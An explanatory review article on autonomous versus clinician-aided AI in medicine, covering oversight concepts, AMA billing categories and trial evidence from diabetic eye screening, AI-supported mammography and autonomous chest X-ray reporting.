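# AI alone, AI in place of clinicians, or clinicians aided by AI: the choice in clinical care

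## The three options and the terms used for them

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in information about a patient, such as a scan, a blood result or the patient's own account, and produces a finding, risk score, diagnosis or prescription that a clinician would otherwise have had to work out. Some systems do one narrow job, such as looking for disease in a photograph of the retina. Others use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can converse, summarise records and propose diagnoses. Health services can let such software act by itself, take over work that a nurse or doctor used to do, or advise a clinician who then decides. These three options overlap, although debate usually treats them as rivals.

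### One prescription, handled three ways

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for four years and is about to run out. Renewing the prescription is routine, but someone has to check that her blood pressure is still under control, that the drug isn't harming her kidneys, and that she hasn't started another medicine that interacts badly with it.

Autonomous AI, or "AI alone", is a system whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. The woman answers questions on her phone, and the software compares her answers with her pharmacy record and latest blood test, then sends the renewal to the pharmacy. If her last potassium result was high, a well-designed system stops and passes her to a doctor, a step called escalation. Utah is already piloting autonomous prescribing, as Henry notes in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency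 and quality are musts*.

Substitution means that AI does work a clinician used to do, whether or not anyone reviews that work. Suppose a nurse used to phone the woman, go through the questions, look up the blood test and draft the renewal for a doctor to sign. If software now does the nurse's part, it has substituted for the nurse, even though the doctor still makes the decision and signs.

In augmentation, AI informs a clinician, who makes the decision. For example, software might show a doctor that a patient's home blood pressure readings have risen gradually since spring and suggest a higher dose of her medication. The doctor may agree, or may question the patient, learn that she has been taking ibuprofen for a bad knee (it can raise blood pressure), and deal with that instead.

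### The two questions underneath

The three options mix two questions: whether a clinician reviews each case before the AI's output takes effect, and whether the AI takes over work that a clinician was doing. Any combination of answers is possible.

| | AI takes over a clinician's work | AI takes over nobody's work |
|---|---|---|
| **No clinician reviews each case** | Software renews prescriptions that a doctor used to renew | An autonomous eye test in a clinic that never had an eye specialist |
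| **A clinician reviews each case** | Software does the work of one of two radiologists, and the other stays in charge | Software suggests a dose to the doctor who was handling the renewal anyway |

The eye test is fully autonomous but puts no one out of work, and the fair comparison for its patients may be with no test at all. With the mammogram, AI removes half of the reading work but a radiologist is still responsible for the result, so the fair comparison is with two human readers. The effect of AI on clinicians' jobs and its safety when nobody checks for errors are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other.

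Published definitions often do not distinguish between the two. In *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of 73 papers on AI in orthopaedics, Yapıcı (2026) defines "replacement" as AI that decides and acts without human oversight or direct legal accountability, and "augmentation" as AI with a human in the loop. He concludes that the evidence supports augmentation. His definition of replacement is demanding, and he also requires the AI to manage unexpected complications, so it is hard to see how any narrow tool could have led him to a different conclusion. On his terms, software that does one radiologist's reading would count as augmentation, even if that radiologist lost sessions to it.

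*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, gives a different definition, in which autonomous AI makes clinical decisions without human oversight and its creator assumes medical liability. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, hosts the article, so this is partly a company's account of its own product. Liability is better left out of the definition, since a system can act alone whether or not its maker has accepted liability.

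A product can also fit more than one cell of the table. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and five co-authors, 2025) proposes a design in which the AI acts alone on some patients and supports a clinician on others, according to delegation criteria fixed beforehand. The blood-pressure software could work this way, renewing uncomplicated prescriptions itself and sending the rest to a doctor with a suggestion attached. The safety of such a scheme depends heavily on how well the criteria sort the cases.

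### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, like a doctor who signs every prescription renewal. A human on the loop monitors the system or samples its decisions, and can step in, but does not approve each one. A pharmacist who reads fifty of the week's automatic renewals every Friday is on the loop, and a patient may well have collected her tablets by then.

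The image of a loop comes from engineering. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) find perhaps its earliest form in work on remotely operated machines. Sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back, and a person can literally be part of the circuit. Wilson and colleagues argue that a decision system has no such circuit, and that "human in the loop" now serves mostly to reassure, much as "green" does on packaging. They propose asking instead who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

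Those questions separate arrangements that share the label "in the loop". One doctor reviewing the woman's renewal has her readings and blood results on the screen, has five minutes, and can change the dose or ring her. Another has 200 renewals to clear in an hour, or 18 seconds for each, and sees the name of a drug above a button marked "approve". *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on legal liability for AI misdiagnosis, calls the mere existence of a review step formal oversight. Meaningful oversight also requires enough time and information, and a reviewer who is competent to judge the output and does not systematically over-accept it.

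That last condition is hard to check. A hospital can count how often its doctors overrule the software, but a low count proves little if the software is nearly always right. The hospital needs to look at cases where the software was wrong, and it has to find them by some means other than the review it is assessing.

Doctors' organisations have mostly asked for a stricter form of the loop. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, adopted a statement on AI in October 2025 that defines a "physician-in-the-loop". Under this definition, a licensed physician must review all AI outputs before they influence care and keeps final authority over them (WMA, 2025). The statement's preamble accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, "but always under human accountability". The two passages are hard to reconcile unless someone can be accountable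 for a decision they never saw.

The practical argument for standing on the loop instead is that people cannot approve every action once software takes long chains of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this point about AI agents in general, not about medicine. It recommends mixing approval at checkpoints with monitoring and batch review, depending on how risky and reversible each action is, and relaxing the approvals as a system proves reliable. In medicine, the argument suits renewing a blood-pressure prescription better than performing an operation. Its weakness is that the Friday pharmacist may not discover that the software mishandles patients with kidney disease until some of them have taken the wrong dose.

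### Billing categories and autonomy scales

In the United States, "autonomous" also has a billing meaning. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes doctors use to bill for their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the code set's editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts software into three classes by its output.

Assistive software provides clinically relevant data without deriving a score or classification or drawing a conclusion, so a physician has to interpret it. Augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score, but leaves interpretation to others. Autonomous software derives such values and produces a clinically meaningful interpretation, with no physician involved in the process. A program that plots the woman's home readings more clearly would probably be assistive. One that uses them to calculate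 her ten-year risk of stroke would be augmentative, and one that recommends a particular change of dose would be autonomous.

The dose program lands in the top class even if a doctor has to approve every change, because the AMA divides "autonomous" again by what the physician does next:

- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must implement or reject it.
- At Level II an action is pending, and there must be a reasonable opportunity to stop it, for example through an alert.
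- At Level III the software starts the treatment itself, which continues unless a physician intervenes.

Level I is ordinary augmentation with a human in the loop. Level III is AI alone with a human on the loop. Level II could be either in practice, depending on whether anyone reads the alert. Under the AMA's terms, a company can therefore call its product autonomous even when a doctor decides every case. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 codes classified under the taxonomy, up from one in 2021.

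Autonomy scales come closer to the question of who decides. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels. Applied to the blood-pressure patient, they would look roughly like this:

| Level | Liu and Liu's name for it | The blood-pressure patient |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Software displays her readings and test results |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software suggests a dose, and a doctor writes the prescription |
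| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software prepares the prescription, and a doctor authorises it before it goes out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Software sends renewals itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software manages her treatment over months, adjusting it as readings arrive |

The most important line is between A2 and A3, where a person stops authorising each case. Everything from A3 upwards is AI alone. Liu and Liu also require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, and the doctor with 18 seconds and one button would struggle to meet that requirement. They assign a level to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so the same program can be at A3 for an unchanged renewal and at A1 for a new drug. Their article is a proposal, and they leave it to independent evaluation to establish whether different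 people would give the same system the same level. They do not treat a higher level as a goal.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the system's capability. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* makes a similar distinction, noting that a highly capable system can have very little authority if a clinician must approve everything it does. A high test score therefore does not show how much authority a system has or should have.

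Loose labels can distort counts. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered studies, looked for trials in which the AI runs in a closed loop, adjusting care in response to its own measurements, or otherwise adapts as it operates. It counted 6 using the label for a trial's stage of maturity and 184 using its autonomy taxonomy. The paper attributes the difference to inconsistent free-text labelling and favours the larger number.

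### Friedman's theorem

Much of the case for augmentation relies on an idea from biomedical informatics, the study of how information serves medicine and biology. Friedman (2009), in *A “Fundamental Theorem” of Biomedical Informatics*, proposed that a person working in partnership with an information resource is "better" than the same person without it. This "theorem" is a statement of the field's purpose and has no proof. Hunter (2010), in *Enhancing Friedman's “Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics”*, summarises its three corollaries: informatics is more about people than technology, the resource must contain something the person does not already know, and whether the theorem holds depends on how person and resource interact. Because of the third corollary, Friedman's original proposal allows for partnerships that do no better than the person alone.

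As an inequality, the claim is

performance(person + computer) > performance(person).

The theorem compares a doctor using software with the same doctor working without it, and does not cover software working alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly, the doctor with software 80, and the software alone 90. The theorem holds, even though patients would have done better with the software alone. Later writers have sometimes attributed a stronger claim to the theorem. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in the journal *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, states it as the pair outperforming either partner alone. The paper then finds that recent experiments contradict the theorem, but they contradict only this stronger version.

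The stronger version has little general support either. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of human-AI combinations, in which the pair did significantly worse than the better partner alone. Working together tended to improve results when the human was the stronger partner and worsen them when the AI was. In medicine, the point is openly disputed. A 2026 essay hosted by Khosla Ventures, an investment firm, predicts that AI alone will probably beat doctors working with AI. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA insists doctors remain central.

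### Terms for error, skill and blame

A doctor working with AI can do worse than the better of the two would alone, for two opposite reasons. Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, as when the software recommends renewal despite a drop in the woman's kidney function and the doctor signs. Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice that is right, as when the doctor dismisses the software's warning about her kidneys. Correcting one can worsen the other, since a doctor trained to distrust the software will also distrust its good advice.

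Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's own ability through reliance on AI. A doctor who has left drug interactions to software for five years may no longer think to ask about ibuprofen. The WMA statement asks health organisations to guard against this with refresher training in simulation and procedures for working when the system is down. Deskilling also makes Friedman's theorem easier to satisfy without any benefit to patients, because the assisted doctor is compared with an unassisted doctor who has become worse.

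Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, and a test has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It flags 90 of the people with the disease and misses 10. It clears 720 of the 900 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 180, so two-thirds of the people it flags are healthy. If the test is used alone, the 10 people it misses get a negative result that no clinician has checked.

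The standard of care is the level of care a reasonable clinician would give, and courts judge negligence against it. It changes with ordinary practice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that once an AI tool is accurate and widely used, a doctor who ignores it could be negligent. A doctor who follows bad advice from the tool can also face a claim, and the article warns that the pressure may lead doctors to defer to the tool against their own judgment.

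## Diabetic eye screening: a diagnosis with no doctor reviewing it

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms early on. American guidelines therefore recommend that people with diabetes have a yearly eye examination, but many don't. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites earlier research that put yearly attendance at 50–60% among people with diabetes on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, and at 30–40% in smaller health systems and low-income city populations.

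In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs taken at a primary care clinic and gives a result without an eye specialist reading the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the product as LumineticsCore.

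### A visit, step by step

The test is for adults with diabetes who have no visual symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff have to check these criteria themselves, and a patient who mentions blurred vision or floaters should see an eye doctor instead.

A member of staff then photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic nerve and once on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. In the trial behind the FDA's decision, the camera operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). The software checks within seconds whether the four images are sharp, well exposed and aimed at the right place. If not, the operator tries again, up to three times. If the images still fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and gets three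 more attempts.

Once the images pass, separate detectors search them for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their findings into one result. This is either more than mild retinopathy, with an instruction to refer the patient, or negative, with an instruction to screen again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). If the images never pass, there is no result, and the rule in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, is to retest the patient at once or refer them.

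The patient's doctor receives the result and arranges any referral, but usually cannot check whether the result is right. An eye specialist will discover the mistake if the software flags a healthy person, but if it misses the disease, nobody will know until the patient's next eye examination.

### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in 2017. After the AI test, a certified photographer took three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the AI test's images, and a scan that shows swelling beneath the retina's surface. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

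Both the software and the readers reached a result for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). The main published figures, 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, come from a statistical model. The model mainly corrected specificity for a change midway through the trial, when the organisers began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases.

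The trial's goals were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and both estimates exceeded them. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because it only had to rule out sensitivity below 75% and specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% goal. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to the more demanding reference standard, the novice photographers and the enrolment of ordinary patients as they came. All three make the lower figure the better guide to practice.

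The missed cases were mostly milder ones. The software flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. Its results were also consistent. According to Innolitics, 24 people were each imaged ten times with different operators and cameras, and 23 of them got the same result every time the software gave one.

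No doctors examined the same patients for comparison. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking into the eye with a lens found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Those figures suggest that the software is at least competitive with an ordinary eye examination, but they come from different patients in earlier decades.

### Errors per 1,000 patients

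The number of mistakes a clinic should expect depends on how common the disease is among the people it tests. In the trial, about one in five people recruited without regard to blood sugar (97 of 500) had more than mild retinopathy. The table applies the headline sensitivity and specificity to that rate and to two lower ones, for 1,000 people with usable photographs.

| People with the disease | Correctly flagged | Missed | Referred without the disease |
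|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 174 | 26 | 74 |
| 100 | 87 | 13 | 84 |
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 88 |

The share of referred people who have the disease ranges from a third at the lowest rate to 70% at the highest. In both cases, the eye clinic sees at most a quarter of the people it would see if everyone went, plus those without a result.

The FDA judged both kinds of error tolerable. Someone referred by mistake gets an eye examination they were due anyway. The disease usually progresses slowly, so if someone is wrongly cleared, it should be caught at the next year's test or at a routine eye appointment. This second argument is weaker. Many people skip their yearly appointment, which is why the software exists, and they may skip the repeat test too, especially after being told they are clear.

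The test is also not designed to detect other eye diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. The labelling tells patients to have separate glaucoma checks, but a patient who takes a negative result to mean their eyes are healthy could be worse off than one who saw an optometrist.

### Three trials of what autonomy achieved

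An accurate screening test doesn't help patients who never have it. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 who attended a diabetes centre. One group was offered the AI exam during their visit, and the other received a referral to an eye doctor and a scripted explanation of why the eye exam mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. The system had no FDA clearance for this age group.

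Much of that difference comes from sparing families a second trip. Taking photographs in the same clinic and having a human read them elsewhere would have done the same. Wolf and colleagues considered comparing AI with that arrangement, but chose referral because it was the standard of care. Their trial is therefore strong evidence for testing patients where they already are, but much weaker evidence on whether a human or AI should read the images.

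A trial in Rwanda comes closer to isolating what the software adds, an immediate answer. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of the field, 275 patients whom the AI had marked for referral either heard at once or waited for a human grader. Of those told at once, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The gain from speed was modest and only just reached statistical significance.

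*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI could save specialists' time at a crowded eye hospital in Bangladesh with three retina specialists. The trial randomised 105 working days. Eligible patients with diabetes had the AI exam every day, but the clinic acted on the results only on the 51 intervention days, when 331 patients with a negative result went home without seeing a specialist. On those days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour, 40% more than the 1.14 on the other days.

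The specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour worked on both AI days and other days, so the gain came entirely from visits that the software completed alone. That is still useful in a hospital with more patients than it can see, and the cases left for the specialists were more serious on average. But the number of treatments scheduled per day did not rise (0.61 on AI days and 0.70 on the others, a difference well within chance). Patients with negative results were also asked to return in three months instead of the usual twelve, so the trial did not test AI screening with the usual follow-up interval.

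### From a completed exam to preserved sight

The three trials measured completed exams, attended referrals and clinic visits, not whether patients kept their sight. For the test to save sight, the software has to flag the disease, the patient has to see an eye doctor, and treatment has to follow in time. In Wolf and colleagues' trial, nine of the 25 young people the software flagged did not see an eye doctor within six months.

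This is the 64% follow-through reported in the trial, against 22% in the referral group. The first percentage covers only patients with a positive result, while the second covers everyone who got a referral. In total, 16 people from the AI group and 18 from the referral group saw an eye doctor. The AI group's visits were better targeted, as none of the 18 had the disease. Even so, when a retina specialist reviewed the AI photographs, the AI's sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 78.9%, which implies that only about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease.

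Attendance at follow-up after a positive result can matter more than the test's accuracy. Of the 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease, and the software flags 174 of them. If 64% of those 174 attend, 111 see an eye doctor. A perfect test would raise that to 128 at the same attendance rate, while the existing test with 80% attendance would raise it to 139.

The benefit also depends on how many patients were already getting their eyes examined. If 22% of the 200 would have seen an eye doctor anyway, the software more than doubles that number from 44. If 55% would have gone, as in the Medicare figures, the number is already 110, and the software adds almost nothing by this count. These estimates are rough because they apply attendance rates from one population to another and assume that an eye doctor finds every case. But they suggest that autonomous screening should go first to clinics whose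 patients rarely get their eyes examined, and that those clinics should phone patients with positive results.

### Why this task suits autonomy

The software determines only whether a person has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. Experts have an agreed scale for grading the disease, so researchers can check the software's results. A chest X-ray, by contrast, can show many diseases, so calling one normal is a much broader claim.

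The input hardly varies either. Every patient has the same set of four photographs taken, on one model of camera, and the software rejects images it cannot use. Otherwise a blurred photograph might pass as a healthy eye. In the trial, 33 people got no result because of poor images, and 10 of them had the disease. A clinic that refers such patients, as the labelling requires, catches those cases. If it sent them home, the share of cases found would fall from 87% to 83%.

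The next step is also clear, because each result leads to a referral, a repeat test or a screening appointment the next year. The software does not choose a treatment or weigh the patient's other illnesses, and an eye doctor examines everyone it flags before any irreversible treatment. The disease progresses slowly, which leaves time to correct many errors if patients come back.

The remaining reason is patients' limited access to eye care. Where eye specialists are scarce, or patients don't get to them, the realistic alternative is often no examination at all, and a test that misses 13% of cases is far better than that. In a town where most patients see a good ophthalmologist every year, replacing that visit with the same test would be harder to justify, because patients would lose the wider examination and attendance would barely increase.

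### Who answers for a mistake

If no doctor reads the images, it is hard to hold one responsible for a misreading. IDx addressed this early by buying liability insurance to cover injuries to patients, Imaging Technology News reported. In *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021) state that Digital Diagnostics "assumes liability for the performance of the AI". Abramoff founded the company and Tava owns shares in it, so the statement is best read as company policy. They argue that the policy helps persuade physicians to accept the AI, which is plausible because few family doctors would want to be sued over a photograph they cannot interpret.

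*Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* summarises the view of Abràmoff and his co-authors that the maker should be liable for harm when a clinic used the device properly and within its labelling, while the clinic remains responsible for proper use. On this view, the maker should be liable if the software clears a diseased eye from four good photographs, and the clinic should be liable if staff test a patient who already has symptoms, or send someone home without a result or a referral.

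The contract can narrow the promise further. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) notes that AI companies may cap what they owe a hospital or require the hospital to compensate them when it is at fault. A clinic should therefore read the terms before relying on the principle. An agreement with the maker also does not by itself settle what a court would expect of the doctor.

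The AMA recommends that developers of autonomous AI accept liability and carry insurance, according to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use*, a consensus paper by retina experts. Few developers seem to have done so. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review from March 2026, still calls the IDx-DR arrangement "innovative but exceptional".

### Payment, uptake and everyday performance

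Since 2021, American clinics have been able to bill for the autonomous exam under CPT code 92229. Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava put the public payment at about $55 that year, and private insurers also began to cover the test. Clinics receive the fee for the exam even if a flagged patient never sees an eye doctor.

Payment has not made the test routine. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a review from December 2025, cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Those who did were more likely to get a referral and a confirmed diagnosis, but this may be because clinics tested people at higher risk. The March 2026 review repeats the maker's report that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, but that figure does not show how many patients each clinic tests.

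Unusable photographs are still a common problem. In the pivotal trial, the software gave no result for 3.9% of patients, and nearly a quarter needed pupil-dilating drops to get one. The drops can take half an hour to work and can blur the patient's vision, so a busy clinic might skip them. It could then refer many people only because their photographs were unusable. Wolf and colleagues note that studies of adults in routine care have found more unusable images when clinics don't dilate pupils. In Bangladesh, where every patient had drops, the software still gave no result for 2.2% of one group and 4.7% of the other.

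Follow-up outside randomised trials looks worse than the 64% among Wolf and colleagues' young patients. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a meta-analysis of six studies, includes an American cohort in which IDx-DR assisted human graders. Within three months, 35% of patients in the AI group (99 of 279) had attended follow-up, about three times the 12% (14 of 117) without the AI.

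Newer products aim to make the photography cheaper and easier. Digital Diagnostics has tested LumineticsGo, which uses a handheld camera and a single image of each eye, at eight primary care sites. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, which the company funded, the camera costs less but captures less of the retina, and at lower contrast. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of a rival autonomous system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of them work for its maker, and they too compared the system with expert readings of the images.

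## Mammograms, chest X-rays and skin lesions: dividing cases between AI and doctors

The autonomous eye test handles every patient in the same way. A hospital can also use software to sort cases, then divide doctors' time according to the results. Two radiologists might read a suspicious mammogram, while only one reads an ordinary one. Under some schemes, no doctor reads the images rated safest. The same system can therefore aid doctors in some cases and work alone in others.

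Breast screening is an obvious place to try dividing cases between AI and doctors. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, although more than 99% of the women screened do not have cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, who spend most of their reading time on normal mammograms.

### How MASAI divided the reading

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which screened women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After a radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the examination to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. 172 women opted out, which left 105,934. The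 women and radiographers did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did.

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10, which determined the next step.

| Risk score | Radiologists reading | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | The score only |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | The score, plus marks on suspicious areas |
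| 10 (high) | Two | The score, plus marks on suspicious areas |
| 9.8 and above (extra high, within the high group) | Two | As above, with an instruction to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

The radiologists saw the score from the start, but were told to read the whole case before turning on the marks. They could send a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. The 0.7% of examinations for which the software failed to produce a score went to the standard two readers.

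In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every image, and only radiologists could clear or recall a woman. For most women, the AI replaced the second reader and advised the first. It decided by itself only how many radiologists would read each woman's images, so the trial did not test AI alone.

The single reader wasn't an independent check on the AI either, because Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score. They wanted to create what they call a "beneficial bias", with fewer needless recalls among low-risk images and more alertness among high-risk ones. This relies on people's tendency to follow a machine, which also causes automation bias. It helps when the score is right, but if an image with a cancer gets a low score, the only radiologist reading it has already been led to expect a normal image.

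### More cancers found with fewer readings

Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's screening results. A year later, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its main result, the number of cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
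|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings by doctors. That reduction is close to the limit for this kind of design, because using one reader instead of two for everyone would cut readings by about half. A scheme that cuts them by much more has to leave some images unread by any doctor.

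The radiologists also often overruled the AI. They recalled 38.9% of the 655 women in the extra-high group, despite the instruction to recall unless the finding was obviously false. Automatic recall based on the score would have sent about 400 more women for further tests, raising total recalls by more than a third.

Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The exception to the increase was invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 cases with AI and 40 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if the AI does tend to score these cancers too low, a single radiologist guided by the score might miss them.

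### Why interval cancers matter more than detection

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a mammogram was judged clear, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the mammogram but missed, while others grew quickly afterward. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

Finding more cancers at screening does not guarantee a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis, and treating them is a harm. But if screening catches dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear before the next round.

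In MASAI the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues wanted to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. The result is good evidence that replacing most second readers with AI did not make screening much worse, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, nevertheless called the 12% fall a clinically relevant improvement in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). An expert panel more cautiously described the fall as nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

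The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appeared afterwards. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 in the AI group and 93 in the other). Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet the totals are about 420 and 355.

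Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and finding them early may help those women. Others may be overdiagnosed, and chance could explain part of the difference. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer (abnormal cells that have not yet invaded surrounding tissue), which is reassuring. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Overdiagnosis raises sensitivity just as useful detection does, so the numbers of advanced cancers at the next round, and eventually of deaths, would be better evidence.

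The trial used one AI program, one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists, in a country that recalls few women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports similar results from two other countries. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI in Denmark, and in a German study of 463,094 women it was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain some of the gain.

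### Mammograms with no reader

In a study in Córdoba, Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues used the same version of Transpara but counted low-risk mammograms as normal without any radiologist reading them. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the study covered 31,301 women and compared this strategy with ordinary double reading.

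The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which is seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with roughly one in MASAI. Both increases came entirely from standard mammograms, while detection and recalls stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

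These results are the closest breast screening has to a test of AI alone, and they favour it more than critics might expect. But the extra detection came from the third of images that radiologists still read with AI support, so it isn't evidence that leaving the other images unread was safe. Counting interval cancers among women with unread mammograms would test this directly, but the reported results cover only detection, recall and workload.

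### ChestLink and DERM

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It searches the image for 75 kinds of abnormality, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. If it finds none and is highly certain, it writes a final report declaring the X-ray normal. Otherwise the X-ray goes to a radiologist.

In 2022 ChestLink became the first autonomous chest X-ray system with a European CE certificate in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices. The imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Both make wider use easier, but they don't show how many hospitals let ChestLink issue reports without human review.

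Oxipit says ChestLink could automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting. Before switching it on, the company runs it on the hospital's past X-rays, perhaps two years' worth, to estimate how many normal ones it can identify with high certainty. This is sensible because a clinic that mostly sees healthy job applicants will have a much higher share of normal X-rays than a hospital chest ward.

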